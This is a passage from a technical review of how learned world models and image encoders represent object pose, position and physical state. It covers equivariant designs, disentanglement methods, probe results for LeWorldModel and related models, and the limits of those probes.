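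The help comes from mechanics. The model encodes two successive frames as rotations and computes the angular velocity Ω from the difference. It multiplies Ω by a learned 3×3 matrix J, which describes how mass is distributed in the object, to get the angular momentum Π. The equation

dΠ/dt = Π × J⁻¹Π

then gives the angular momentum at later times. From this the model computes future orientations and draws the corresponding pictures. Training penalizes differences between the predicted and actual pictures, and between the predicted orientations and those encoded from the actual frames.

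Across 30 predicted frames of a uniform cube, the model's mean squared pixel error was 0.0040, compared with 0.0094 for the best of three alternatives. The alternatives were better on two of the six datasets, including one of an unevenly weighted prism. Mason and colleagues call the latent interpretable, but they report only pixel errors and never compare the latent orientation with the true one.

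Even a perfect fit would not determine the reference frames. If every R becomes ARB, for fixed rotations A and B, and J becomes BᵀJB, the equations still hold and the decoder can learn to produce the same images. A changes the frame of the surroundings, and B changes that of the object. To interpret the latent, a person would need a few images with known orientations. The experiment also used one object at a time, so the latent didn't have to separate orientation from shape.

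Ferraro, Van de Maele and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Shape and Pose for Object-Centric Deep Active Inference Models*, tried to separate an object's pose from its shape. Their encoder outputs 8 pose components and 16 shape components. When the camera moves around the object, the network receives the movement as input and uses it to update only the pose components. During training, the researchers also swapped the shape codes of two objects while keeping the pose codes, so the decoder had to draw one object's shape in the other's pose.

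They trained a separate network for each of four categories, using 15 objects per category. For bottles, the shape components stayed nearly constant as the pose changed, but for mugs, shape and pose remained entangled. Symmetry can explain at most part of this difference. A bottle looks much the same when it turns about its long axis, so there is less pose to separate. But bowls are also symmetrical, and in a test of moving the camera to match a target view, the design clearly beat an alternative for bottles and cans but not for bowls.

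The alternative model in that test received the true camera viewpoint as an input, so it didn't need to store pose in its embedding. The embedding still contained pose information, mixed with shape. Reserving a place for pose therefore doesn't keep pose information out of the other components.

### Known motions

A mobile robot that measures its own movements can calculate how its viewpoint has changed, even without having the absolute pose of anything it sees. Marchetti, Tegnér and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Representation Learning via Class-Pose Decomposition*, used this kind of information to train an embedding with a class part and a pose part. The pose part is an element of the group of possible motions, such as a rotation matrix for a freely turning chair or a pair of coordinates for a shape sliding across a picture.

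Each training example consists of an image x, an image y and the motion g that turns the first scene into the second. Writing c for the class part and p for the pose part, the basic loss is

d(c(y), c(x)) + d(p(y), g·p(x)),

where d measures distance. The first term keeps the class part unchanged when the object moves. The second requires the pose part to move exactly as the object did. A further term pushes the class parts of different images apart, because otherwise the network could give every object the same class.

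If the network fits this perfectly and assigns pose part h to a chair in its reference orientation, it must assign Rh when the chair is rotated by R. The loss does not determine h, which can differ for every chair, so the method recovers orientation exactly but in an unknown frame for each object. One labeled image per object is enough to find h. Without it, a probe trained on one chair may fail on the next because their frames can differ, which is also why mismatched dataset conventions lower scores.

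"Class" also has a narrower meaning here than usual. It covers every property that the known motions can't change, so two mugs with different handles, or two that differ only in color, belong to different classes. The theory also assumes that every motion changes the image, which excludes an unmarked bottle turning about its axis.

Marchetti and colleagues tested the embedding by encoding an image, applying a series of known motions to its embedding, and checking whether the closest match among a batch of 32 random images was the correct final image. The main alternative used the same type of encoder and the same known motions, but learned its own rule for how a motion changes the embedding.

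| Scene | Method | Correct after 1 motion | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three chairs, any orientation | Class and pose parts | 98% | 94% | 94% |
| Three chairs, any orientation | Learned rule | 98% | 88% | 78% |
| Several sprites moving separately | Class and pose parts | 100% | 93% | 93% |
| Several sprites moving separately | Learned rule | 100% | 28% | 11% |

Multiplying rotation matrices gives the exact combined rotation, however many there are, while small errors in a learned rule accumulate.

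The test checks orientation only coarsely. A batch of 32 images of three chairs contains about ten views of the correct chair, and the closest of ten random orientations is typically about 60 degrees from the correct one, so an embedding that was wrong by 20 degrees would usually pass. The test would also miss rare jumps in the embedding. The chair model should have such jumps because its encoder outputs three ordinary numbers (an axis multiplied by an angle) before converting them to a rotation.

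### Equivariance built into the network

The class and pose design has to learn to respond correctly to motion, whereas an equivariant architecture does so whatever its weights are. Wang (2026) studied equivariant world models in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*. The embedding in these models is a list of vectors, and rotating the scene applies the same rotation to every vector. The part that predicts the next embedding is also equivariant.

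The model is equally accurate at every orientation because its predicted embedding F and the correct embedding E turn by the same rotation ρ when the whole scene turns. The new error is ρF − ρE = ρ(F − E), which is as large as the original error F − E because rotation doesn't change a vector's length.

Wang trained models on a limited range of orientations and tested them on others. With three-dimensional point clouds, an ordinary network's error was typically 17 times as high at the worst new orientation. With recorded movements of a real robot arm, the ordinary network's error rose 11-fold over random rotations. The equivariant network's error didn't change in either test.

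The equivariant model was equally accurate across orientations, but its squared error on the point clouds was still about 0.2 to 0.4 times that of predicting no change. On the orientations used in training, it had no consistent advantage over the ordinary network. When the ordinary network also trained on rotated copies of the data, its error at new orientations was only 1.06 to 1.46 times its usual level, so more varied data can provide most of the practical benefit of equivariance.

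These inputs were coordinates, which a program can rotate by multiplying them by a matrix. A program can't rotate the mug in a photograph this way, because turning the mug reveals a side the photograph didn't show. A network therefore has to learn equivariance to three-dimensional rotation from examples when its inputs are ordinary images.

Every vector in an equivariant embedding rotates with the object. The vectors' common orientation describes pose, while their lengths and the angles between them stay fixed and can describe shape. Because pose and shape are not in separate components, reading the shape requires computing these lengths and angles.

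### Approximate measurements

Physically Interpretable World Models, the design by Mao and colleagues introduced earlier, are given more direct information about the physical system. The training data include a rough measurement of each physical variable, such as a position or an angle, and the researchers supply the form of the equations of motion. The model learns 4 to 10 unknown constants in those equations, such as a mass or a length.

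The researchers simulate measurements from an imprecise sensor. For a variable with a known range, they choose an interval width δ of 0%, 5% or 10% of that range. They shift the true value by a random amount of up to half the width in either direction, center an interval on the result and draw 50 samples from it. Training pulls the physical part of the latent toward the average of the samples.

This supervision is more precise than the word "interval" suggests. At δ = 10%, the average of the samples typically differs from the true value by about 3% of the range, and these errors average out to zero. A network trained with squared error on many images can therefore learn values more accurate than its labels. It couldn't correct a constant bias this way, such as that of a sensor that always reads 5% too high.

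Mao and colleagues compared one-stage and two-stage designs. In the one-stage design, a single encoder produces both the physical variables and the visual detail. In the two-stage design, an autoencoder first learns to reconstruct images without physical labels. The researchers then freeze it and train a second network to compute the physical variables from its embedding. Each design has a continuous version and a discrete version, which replaces the encoder's output with vectors from a learned list of 512. The table shows the error in the physical variables computed from images.

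| Design | Small robot car, δ = 0% | δ = 5% | δ = 10% | Lunar lander, δ = 0% | δ = 5% | δ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-stage, continuous | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| One-stage, discrete | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Two-stage, continuous | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Two-stage, discrete | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The paper describes these figures in one place as mean squared errors from the averaged labels and in another as root-mean-square errors from the true state, so it is safer to use them to compare designs than to judge accuracy in physical units. The two-stage discrete design was best in five of the six columns. The paper also reports that the learned constants were close to the true ones for the lander and for a cart balancing a pole.

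The second stage of the winning design is essentially a nonlinear probe on a frozen autoencoder. Its success suggests that the autoencoder had learned to encode the physical state without physical labels, and that the labels were needed mainly to find that state in the embedding. Forcing the physical variables into reserved components of the embedding during image training generally gave larger errors. The paper's explanation is that a single encoder has to keep fine visual detail for reconstruction while ignoring it for the physical variables.

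### One pose code for many shapes

Wen, Li and colleagues found in *DISP6D* that even with exact pose labels, no single mapping from rotations to pose codes works for every object, because objects differ in symmetry. A cup looks different from the left and from the right, so the two views need different codes, while a plain bottle looks identical from both sides, so its two views need the same code.

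Differences in symmetry between objects are a deeper problem than differences in frame. Multiplying by a fixed rotation can correct a frame, but it can't match a cup's orientations one-to-one with a bottle's. The distinguishable orientations of a cup form a copy of SO(3), while those of a bottle form a sphere, because only the direction of the bottle's axis is visible.

The system's encoder turns an image into a shape code and a pose code, each with 128 components. Recovering the rotation from the pose code also requires the shape code, because the pose code for a given rotation depends on the object's shape. A small network combines the shape code with a description of a rotation to predict the pose code that shape would produce at that rotation. The system does this for 5,000 reference rotations and picks the one whose predicted code is most similar to the actual pose code.

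The researchers trained on computer-generated images and tested on photographs of six kinds of household object, including mugs and bottles. The table gives average precision, in percent, counting a prediction as correct if its rotation error is below the stated limit.

| How the system predicts pose codes | 5° | 10° | 20° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the rotation alone | 4.7 | 15.7 | 36.9 | 72.4 |
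| From rotation and shape, joined in one list | 7.5 | 27.3 | 61.8 | 84.3 |
| From products of rotation and shape components | 9.1 | 30.9 | 64.4 | 84.3 |

Using the shape roughly doubled precision at the stricter limits. Most of the gain came from including the shape, and how it was combined with the rotation mattered less. The gain also depended on a training term that separates the codes of different shapes. When Wen and colleagues removed that term, precision at 10 degrees fell to 15.2%, no better than without shape.

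A robot's readout may need to identify the object before it can interpret the pose. A single pose probe could score poorly across many classes because their symmetries differ, even if every dataset used the same conventions and the encoder kept all the visible pose information.

### New combinations of category and viewpoint

An embedding that separates pose from class should handle a familiar object in a pose that the network has seen only in other objects. Spandan Madan and colleagues tested this in *When and how do CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations?* (2020). They trained image networks on labels for both category and viewpoint but left out some combinations. For example, a network might train on buses seen from the front and cars seen from every side, then have to identify both the category and the viewpoint of a bus seen from the left.

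One study compared a shared network, which predicts an object's category and viewpoint from the same layers, with two separate networks, one for each task. Sharing helped on combinations of category and viewpoint that appeared in training, but the separate networks did significantly better on new combinations. Training on more combinations also helped a lot, even when the total number of images stayed the same.

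Networks that did better on new combinations of category and viewpoint had more specialized neurons. Some neurons responded to category regardless of viewpoint, and others to viewpoint regardless of category. Other researchers build a similar separation into their networks by hand, but here it emerged from training on varied data labeled with both category and viewpoint.

The result counts against the idea that shared layers automatically line up the poses of different classes, as in DiCarlo and Cox's simulated neurons. A shared network trained with exact labels for both category and viewpoint still learned to estimate viewpoint in a way that depended partly on the categories it had seen. Training without viewpoint labels puts even less pressure on an image network to separate the two, although a large and varied training set might partly compensate for the missing labels.

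### From designed networks to ordinary ones

The designed networks show that a standard architecture can compute a well-organized embedding. Marchetti and colleagues used ResNet-18, a common image network, and changed only its outputs and training. An ordinary network that lacks separate pose and class parts may therefore still be able to compute them.

Their comparison also shows how much the training goal matters. The version with a learned rule had the same type of encoder and the same known motions, and it matched the designed version after a single turn of a chair, so its embedding must have contained at least a rough orientation. But nothing required the orientation to occupy its own components. When the researchers plotted a three-component version, the chairs weren't separated and the geometry of their rotations wasn't visible. This was a harsh test, because three components are too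 few for a continuous copy of SO(3). The researchers didn't train probes to check whether orientation was linearly readable in the larger version.

That version resembles many world models, which receive a robot's actions along with its images but have no fixed rule for how an action should change the embedding. These inputs provide much of the information needed to separate pose from object class, but without such a rule, the models are not forced to separate them.

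## Reading physical state from world models

Researchers have probed one family of world models that learn from images and actions without pose labels. In simple simulated scenes, position is easy to read from the embedding. Orientation scores are lower and vary much more with the training method, the object and how researchers represent the angle.

### How LeWorldModel learns

*LeWorldModel*, published by Lucas Maes and colleagues in March 2026, introduced the original model in this family. Its encoder is a small vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into square patches and combines information across them. The encoder turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into an embedding of 192 numbers. The predictor, another transformer, takes the embeddings of up to three recent frames, along with the robot's actions, and predicts the embedding of the next frame.

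Training minimizes

‖ẑ − z‖² + λ · SIGReg,

where z is the next frame's actual embedding, ẑ is the predicted one, and λ is 0.1. SIGReg is the regularizer that LeJEPA uses to keep the encoder from giving every picture the same embedding. It computes weighted sums of the embedding's components along 1,024 random directions, and penalizes each sum whose distribution differs from a standard Gaussian.

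Neither term refers to an object, a position or an angle. The only physical quantities the network receives are the robot's actions, which don't specify where the objects are. The theorem about Gaussian embeddings covers an idealized version of this training, but these tasks violate several of its assumptions.

### Position and angle in Push-T

Push-T is a simulated two-dimensional task in which a round pusher must push a T-shaped block to a target position and angle. The researchers trained LeWorldModel on 20,000 expert episodes, froze the encoder, and fitted linear and MLP probes to its embeddings. They did the same for two other world models, PLDM and DINO-WM. PLDM also learns from scratch, but its loss has seven terms. DINO-WM trains only a predictor and takes its embeddings from DINOv2, an image encoder pretrained on about 124 million images. The table gives Pearson's r between the probes'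 predictions and the true values.

| Quantity | Probe | PLDM | LeWorldModel | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher position | Linear | 0.955 | 0.974 | 0.977 |
| Pusher position | MLP | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Block position | Linear | 0.938 | 0.986 | 0.997 |
| Block position | MLP | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Block angle | Linear | 0.745 | 0.902 | 0.979 |
| Block angle | MLP | 0.972 | 0.990 | 0.995 |

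The mean squared errors in the paper for LeWorldModel and PLDM are close to 1 − r², which implies that the targets had a variance of 1 and that R² is roughly r². LeWorldModel's linear probe therefore explains about 81% of the variance in the block's angle, and its MLP probe explains about 98%. The embedding contains nearly all the information about the angle, but a weighted sum can't extract all of it. For the block's position, the linear probe alone explains about 97% of the variance.

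A probe can have a high correlation (r) and still make large errors, as one DINO-WM result shows. Its linear probe for the pusher's position has an r of 0.977, slightly higher than LeWorldModel's, but a mean squared error of 1.888, compared with LeWorldModel's 0.052. If the targets again had a variance of 1, R² would be about −0.9. The predictions rise and fall with the true position but are badly wrong in scale or offset, so a controller that used them would move the pusher to the wrong place.

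### A raw angle or a heading vector

The cause of the gap between the two probes for the block's angle is unclear, because *LeWorldModel* doesn't specify whether the target was a single number or a heading vector (cos θ, sin θ). It was probably a single number, because Donninelli and Panizon (2026) used "the dataset's scalar block angle" when they probed *GOLeWM*, a later model that divides the scene into objects, on the same task.

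In that case, even a perfect circular embedding gives a linear R² of only 0.61 when all headings are equally common. PLDM's R² of about 0.55 is close to that limit, so its embedding could store the heading almost perfectly despite the poor score.

LeWorldModel's 0.81 is above the limit, which has two possible explanations. The embedding may also contain faster-varying functions of the heading. Adding sin 2θ raises the limit to 0.76, and then adding sin 3θ raises it to 0.83. The other explanation is that the headings may not be evenly spread, which is likely when experts keep pushing the block toward a target. Probing cos θ and sin θ separately would show how much of the gap between the probes is real.

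The MLP could also have large errors in a narrow range of headings, like the one on the turntable, without this being apparent from its score. Its mean squared error for the angle is 0.021. With evenly spread headings, a readout would have the same error if it were perfect outside a band about 8 degrees wide and swung continuously from one end of the scale to the other within it.

### The cube

In the three-dimensional cube task from the OGBench benchmark, a robot arm picks up a cube and puts it down somewhere else. Yaw is rotation about the vertical axis.

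| Quantity | LeWorldModel, linear r | LeWorldModel, MLP r | DINO-WM, linear r | DINO-WM, MLP r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube position | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.998 |
| Cube yaw | 0.062 | 0.164 | 0.176 | 0.304 |
| Cube orientation, as a quaternion | 0.087 | 0.224 | 0.257 | 0.411 |
| Gripper position | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| Gripper yaw | 0.124 | 0.213 | 0.828 | 0.917 |
| Arm joint angles | 0.706 | 0.742 | 0.808 | 0.870 |

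The cube's position can be read almost perfectly from the embedding, but its yaw seems almost entirely absent. The paper concludes that fine rotational information is hard to encode in compact latent spaces, whatever the training method.

A simpler explanation is the cube's symmetry. A plain cube looks the same after a quarter turn, so a picture can show its yaw only up to a multiple of 90 degrees, while the label distinguishes all four orientations. If yaw is spread evenly over 360 degrees, its variance is 360²/12, or 10,800 square degrees. The picture determines only the position within a 90-degree range, which has a variance of 90²/12, or 675. A perfect encoder with a perfect probe would therefore have an R² of 675/10,800, or 1/16, and an r of 0.25.

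LeWorldModel's 0.164 is not far below that limit. DINO-WM's 0.304 is slightly above it, probably because the yaws were not quite evenly spread or were correlated with something visible, such as the angle of a gripper holding the cube. The low scores are therefore very weak evidence about how well either network encodes rotation. A fair target would repeat every quarter turn, as cos 4θ and sin 4θ do.

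Gripper yaw is better evidence of a real weakness in LeWorldModel. A probe on DINO-WM's embeddings predicts yaw with an r of 0.917, so images from this task must contain most of the information, but the same measure for LeWorldModel is only 0.213. The researchers also trained a decoder to turn embeddings into images. Its images of LeWorldModel's predictions for the cube task showed the right overall layout but partly lost the gripper's angle. LeWorldModel seems either not to encode this pose variable or to encode it in a form that a small MLP can't recover. DINO-WM has an advantage in this comparison because it uses about 200 times as many tokens, or separate vectors, for each image.

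### Changes in training mostly affect the angle

Later models keep most of LeWorldModel's design, which makes it easier to see what affects the readouts. *Sub-JEPA* (Zhao, Nie and colleagues, 2026) loosens the Gaussian requirement. Its regularizer projects the embedding into several fixed random subspaces (for Push-T, 16 subspaces of 12 dimensions each) and applies the requirement only to these projections. On Push-T, the linear probe's r rose from 0.986 to 0.988 for the block's position but fell from 0.902 to 0.884 for its angle. The MLP scores hardly changed.

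Zhao and colleagues suggest that the angle is harder to recover from Sub-JEPA than from LeWorldModel because Sub-JEPA's subspaces break up the angle's structure. That alone would not hurt a linear probe, which can combine information from all 192 components of the embedding. The difference may also be due to chance. When Donninelli and Panizon trained their own model three times, the correlation (r) between the true angle and a linear probe's predictions from the whole-scene embedding ranged from 0.850 to 0.875, a wider spread than the difference between Sub-JEPA and LeWorldModel.

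*Fast LeWorldModel* reports a larger change. LeWorldModel predicts one step ahead and feeds its predictions back in to look further. The fast version takes up to five action blocks in sequence and predicts the embedding after each one directly from the current embedding. For the physical block's angle, r falls from 0.902 to 0.828 with a linear probe but rises from 0.990 to 0.995 with an MLP probe. The linear probe's squared error rises by about 70%, while the MLP probe's falls by more than half. Position scores are the same or slightly better with both probes.

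The new training objective therefore seems to have preserved more information about the angle but encoded it less linearly. According to the paper, the embeddings hold more information because predicting several steps ahead requires details that affect later contact and motion. The less linear encoding fits the earlier argument that a powerful predictor has little need for linear codes.

### One slot per object

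LeWorldModel represents the whole scene in a single embedding. GOLeWM divides the image among a few vectors called slots, which compete for each location. On Push-T it uses four slots of 128 numbers each. The model predicts how each slot will change, and it also combines the slots into one whole-scene embedding, trained the same way as LeWorldModel's. It receives no object labels. The table gives linear r for one training run.

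| What the probe reads from | Pusher position | Block position | Block angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot that covers the background | 0.676 | 0.884 | 0.397 |
| Slot that covers the pusher | 0.999 | 0.873 | 0.526 |
| Slot that covers part of the block | 0.915 | 0.963 | 0.677 |
| Slot that covers the block | 0.688 | 0.999 | 0.934 |
| All four slots | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| Whole-scene embedding | 0.983 | 0.992 | 0.850 |

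A person inspecting the scene can read the block's position almost exactly from the block's slot, and its angle nearly as well as from all the slots together. Combining the slots into one embedding made the angle harder to read in all three runs.

The separation is incomplete, because the pusher's slot also predicts the block's position (r = 0.873). In another run there was no separation, and a single slot gave the best linear readouts of the pusher's position (0.996), the block's position (0.998) and the block's angle (0.908). Some of the overlap may come from the task rather than the network, since the pusher spends much of its time next to the block and its position roughly indicates the block's. A probe given only the pusher's true coordinates would measure how well they predict the block's position, but the paper doesn't include one.

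### Point clouds and a real robot

*Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (Oberweger, Schwingshackl and Murschitz, 2026) replaces pictures with point clouds, lists of 3D points like those a laser scanner produces, and compares two training objectives using the same encoder and predictor. Point-LeWM uses SIGReg, while Point-Delta-JEPA is trained to recover the robot's last five actions from the change in the embedding. Recovering the actions also stops the encoder from giving every scene the same embedding.

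In simulation, linear probes recovered positions from both Point-LeWM and Point-Delta-JEPA with an R² of at least 0.94. For the angle of the Push-T block, a linear probe reached 0.89 with Point-LeWM and 0.66 with Point-Delta-JEPA. An MLP probe reached 0.99 and 0.96, respectively.

The researchers then trained both models on 1,999 recordings of a person operating a real robot arm in front of a single depth camera, and probed them on 400 more. This time Point-Delta-JEPA did much better. From one frame, an MLP probe predicted the gripper's position to within 2.1 cm, its orientation to within 7.9 degrees, and its opening width to within 1.1 cm. With Point-LeWM, the position error was 5.5 cm, and the probe recovered hardly anything about orientation or width.

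These results reverse the ranking from Push-T, and a plausible reason is that the actions move the gripper directly. To predict the actions from two embeddings, a network needs those embeddings to encode how the gripper turned. The Push-T block turns only when the pusher touches it, so the actions carry much less information about its angle. If this explanation is right, the best training objective depends on whether the goal is to read the pose of the robot or of the objects around it. The real-robot test covered only the gripper, so it provides no evidence about reading the poses of real objects.

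### What the scores need to beat

LeWorldModel, Sub-JEPA, Fast LeWorldModel and GOLeWM compare their probe scores only with those of other trained models. None of them includes raw pixels or an untrained network, the two baselines in Li and colleagues' account of learned world models.

This is a serious gap for position. In Two-Room, a navigation task in this family, the agent is a red dot that moves between two rooms. The dot's horizontal position is the average column number of its pixels, weighted by the brightness the dot adds to each. If the background stays fixed and the dot always covers the same number of pixels, this average is a weighted sum of pixel values, so a linear probe could read the position from the raw image with almost no error. LeWorldModel's linear r of 0.996 on this task therefore shows that training didn't destroy the position, but not that training made it readable.

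The linear R² of 0.81 for the block's angle in Push-T is more impressive than the 0.97 for its position, because angle is harder to recover from raw pixels with a linear probe. Such a probe computes a weighted sum of the pixels. Averaged over every place the block could be, that sum is the same whichever way the block faces, because each part of the block passes over every pixel once, apart from effects at the edges. If the block's position were evenly spread and unrelated to its angle, the probe would therefore have an R² of about zero for angle. The real baseline is likely higher, because experts push the block toward one target, so its position and angle are probably related.

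For planning, Oberweger and colleagues tested something close to a raw-input baseline. They divided space into cells and described each cell by 25 simple statistics, such as the number of points and their average position. A world model built on these statistics solved 56% of Push-T episodes, compared with 47% for one built on features from Utonia, a large pretrained encoder. In Two-Room, the pretrained features did better, with 94% against 84%.

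The MLP probes need a further check because a flexible probe may compute much of the answer itself instead of reading it from the embedding. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks for this purpose in 2019, in research on language models. They gave each word a random label and measured how well a probe could learn the labels. A version for Push-T could divide the table into small squares, assign each square a random number, and train the probe to output the number for the block's current square. If an MLP predicted the random numbers almost as well as the block's angle, its score for the angle would mostly reflect the probe's flexibility.

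Probes can also underestimate what an embedding contains. In all three GOLeWM runs, the MLP probe predicted the block's angle better from the best single slot than from all four slots together, even though the four include that slot. In one run, it scored 0.978 with the best slot and 0.952 with all four. Each probe learned from only 2,380 frames, and the extra inputs probably led it to fit noise. A low MLP score is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

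Correlated variables create false positives. Each embedding in the cube task comes from one still picture, which can't show how fast a joint is moving. DINO-WM's MLP probe nevertheless predicted joint velocities with an r of 0.852, probably because the arm followed a script, so the arm's posture usually indicated its next movement. If so, the probe relies on the script's movement patterns and would fail when tested on episodes from a different controller.

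Another check doesn't use probes. *LeWorldModel* compares the predictor's error before and after a sudden change in the scene. When an object jumped to a random place, the error rose significantly in all three environments tested. When an object changed color, the increase was smaller and not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the model's predictions depend on position. The researchers didn't run the matching test for orientation, which would have been to suddenly rotate an object in place.

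The simulated scenes are also very simple. The state of Push-T is five numbers, two for the pusher's position and three for the block's position and angle, while the embedding has 192 components. The object's shape never varies within a task, whether it is the T-shaped block or the cube. The experiments don't test whether one pose readout works for several classes of object or in a cluttered room.

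### Better readouts and better planning

These models are built for planning, and their planner compares embeddings directly, without a probe. To reach a goal image, it samples 300 random action sequences, predicts the embedding each would lead to, and measures that embedding's squared distance from the goal's. It then samples new sequences similar to the best 30 and repeats. If the embedding were a rotated copy of the true variables, this distance would equal the squared distance between the true states, so it is reasonable to expect models with more accurate probe readouts to plan better.

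In Two-Room, models with a more accurate linear readout of the agent's position did not reach the goal more often. The readout had r = 0.996 for both LeWorldModel and PLDM, but LeWorldModel reached the goal in 87% of episodes and PLDM in 97%. DINO-WM had by far the worst readout, at r = 0.824, and reached the goal in every episode.

The pattern on Push-T is not much clearer. The success rates in the table come from matching evaluation settings, and the GOLeWM figures are averages over three training runs.

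| Embedding | Linear r for block angle | Push-T success |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 0.979 | 74% |
| GOLeWM, slots | 0.936 | 96% |
| LeWorldModel | 0.902 | 85% |
| Sub-JEPA | 0.884 | 89% |
| GOLeWM, whole scene | 0.866 | 88% |
| PLDM | 0.745 | 78% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about zero. It is 0.7 without DINO-WM, but only five models then remain. Oberweger and colleagues found that, as expected, Point-LeWM succeeded more often (84%) than Point-Delta-JEPA (71%), whose block angle is harder to read linearly. They consider this consistent with the difference in how the two models encode the angle. However, the angle is about as hard to read linearly from Fast LeWorldModel as from Point-Delta-JEPA, and Fast LeWorldModel matched LeWorldModel's 96% success on Push-T in a direct comparison.

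One reason for the weak connection is that a probe can rescale the embedding, while the planner uses it as it is. Suppose an embedding stores a block's position x and angle θ as (x, 0.01θ). A linear probe can multiply the second component by 100 to recover the angle exactly. But in the planner's squared distance, an error of 1 in the angle adds only 0.0001, while an error of 1 in position adds 1. The planner would put the block in the right place but ignore its angle. In GOLeWM, a linear probe reads the block's position with an r of 0.884 from the background slot, even though that slot accounts for less than 0.01% of the variance in the four slots.

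The same reasoning may explain Two-Room. The agent's position is only two numbers, but SIGReg pushes all 192 components of the embedding to vary equally and independently, so the encoder has to fill the other 190 dimensions with something, such as nonlinear functions of the position. If it fully satisfied SIGReg, the two directions that a linear probe needs would contribute only about 1% of the squared distance between embeddings.

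GOLeWM's results support this explanation. In Two-Room, the agent's position can be read from both its slots and its whole-scene embedding with an r of at least 0.999. The variance of the whole-scene embedding is spread over about 46 directions, as measured by effective rank, and that of the slots over about 10. Planning succeeded in 90% of episodes with the whole-scene embedding and in almost 100% with the slots. The two also use different predictors, which could explain the difference in success. But Sub-JEPA, which relaxes SIGReg, also lowered the effective rank and raised success in Two-Room from 84% to 95%.

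Planning can fail almost completely when distances between embeddings don't reflect a variable that the task needs. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* shows this with two balls in a box. A white ball bounces around by itself, and a red ball moves only in response to actions. The task is to bring the red ball to a target without hitting the white one. For pairs of frames, the researchers compared the distance between the embeddings with the distance each ball had moved. With LeWorldModel's usual training, the rank correlation was 0.42 for the white ball and −0.01 for the red one. Over four planning steps, 1.1% of plans succeeded.

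They then added a small network during training that had to predict sines and cosines of the balls' bounding-box coordinates from the embedding. The correlation for the red ball rose to 0.43, and success to 92.4%. This required position labels from the simulator, so the improved model is no longer evidence of what training without labels can discover. The comparison does show that an embedding can satisfy SIGReg and still be almost useless for the task.

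In two other environments, the cube task and Reacher (the two-joint arm), the correlation between embedding distances and physical distances was at most 0.02, with or without the added network. Planning still succeeded in 66% to 70% of cube episodes and 85% to 90% of Reacher episodes. The cube figure is less impressive because random actions solved 46% of cube episodes in the tests by Oberweger and colleagues. Random actions solved only 11% of Reacher episodes, so there the planner must have used information that overall distances between embeddings don't reflect.

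## Pose information in general image encoders and in visual cortex

Each world model in the previous section learned from a single simulated task. Robot builders often start instead from an encoder someone else has trained on millions of varied photographs. Such an encoder must handle thousands of kinds of object, and it usually trains on separate images, without the actions and neighboring video frames that world models receive.

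### What augmentations remove

Many general encoders learn from augmentations, which are random changes to an image such as cropping or color shifts. As in LeJEPA, one part of the objective pulls together the embeddings of related views, here two altered copies of the same photograph, and another prevents the encoder from giving every image the same embedding.

Suppose one component stores a mug's horizontal position in the frame. Two random crops of a photograph put the mug in different places, so the component's value differs between them. If the component has variance 1 and the two positions are independent, the average squared difference is 2. A component that indicates whether the object is a mug has the same value in both crops, so it adds no penalty.

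Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. They call the variables that augmentations never change "content" and the rest "style". For an image x, an altered copy x̃ and an encoder g, training minimizes the average of

‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖²

minus the entropy of the embedding, which is larger when embeddings are more spread out. An encoder that ignores style and spreads the content evenly over its range achieves the lowest possible value on both terms. Any other optimal encoder must therefore also give both copies the same embedding, which it can't do if the embedding depends on style. The optimal embedding is an invertible function of the content variables and nothing else. That function can be nonlinear, so even the content may not be linearly readable. The theorem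 also assumes that the image determines all the variables, that each style variable has some chance of changing, and that the embedding has exactly as many components as there are content variables.

*Towards Disentangled Representation Learning in Practice* (Sharma, 2024) concludes that the usual augmentations preserve an object's class but tend to discard its position, hue and rotation. The evidence comes from rendered pictures of seven objects, including a teapot, a hare and a cow. The researchers trained encoders with eight components and used nonlinear probes for the continuous variables. The table gives accuracy for class, where guessing would score 0.14, and R² in the other columns.

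| Augmentation | Class | Object position | Object rotation | Object hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color changes | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| Turning the image | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Large crops and color changes | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| Small crops and color changes | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.30 |

Crops alone remove nearly all the information about position and rotation, as the theorem predicts, but the standard recipe of crops and color changes leaves a good deal of both. One reason is that position and rotation depend on class in this dataset, so class information partly predicts them. This doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because when the researchers re-rendered each object at a new rotation instead of altering the picture, the encoder still identified the class perfectly, but the R² for rotation was only 0.28. The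 R² of 0.74 for rotation with crops and color changes therefore probably reflects some real information about rotation. Most of that information is in a nonlinear form, since a linear probe on the same embedding averaged about 0.18.

The choice of layer matters even more. Users of this kind of encoder commonly remove its last layers after training and take the embedding from an earlier one. In the same experiment with large crops and color changes, a nonlinear probe on an earlier layer with 100 components recovered the three rotation angles with an R² of 0.85 to 0.90 and the three position coordinates with 0.83 to 0.92. The pressure from augmentations that Sharma describes acts most strongly on the final output, and the layers that people use can keep much of the pose.

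As a remedy, Sharma proposes training on pairs in which every variable can change, as in the theorem about LeJEPA. Natural video could supply such pairs. In two video collections with labeled objects, position and size changed from frame to frame, usually by a little and occasionally by a lot.

### Probing position and viewpoint

The best-known general encoders are vision transformers, which produce one vector for each patch of the image. Many also produce a summary vector, called the CLS token, for the whole image. Meta trained DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 on images without labels. CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with their captions, and MAE learns to fill in hidden patches.

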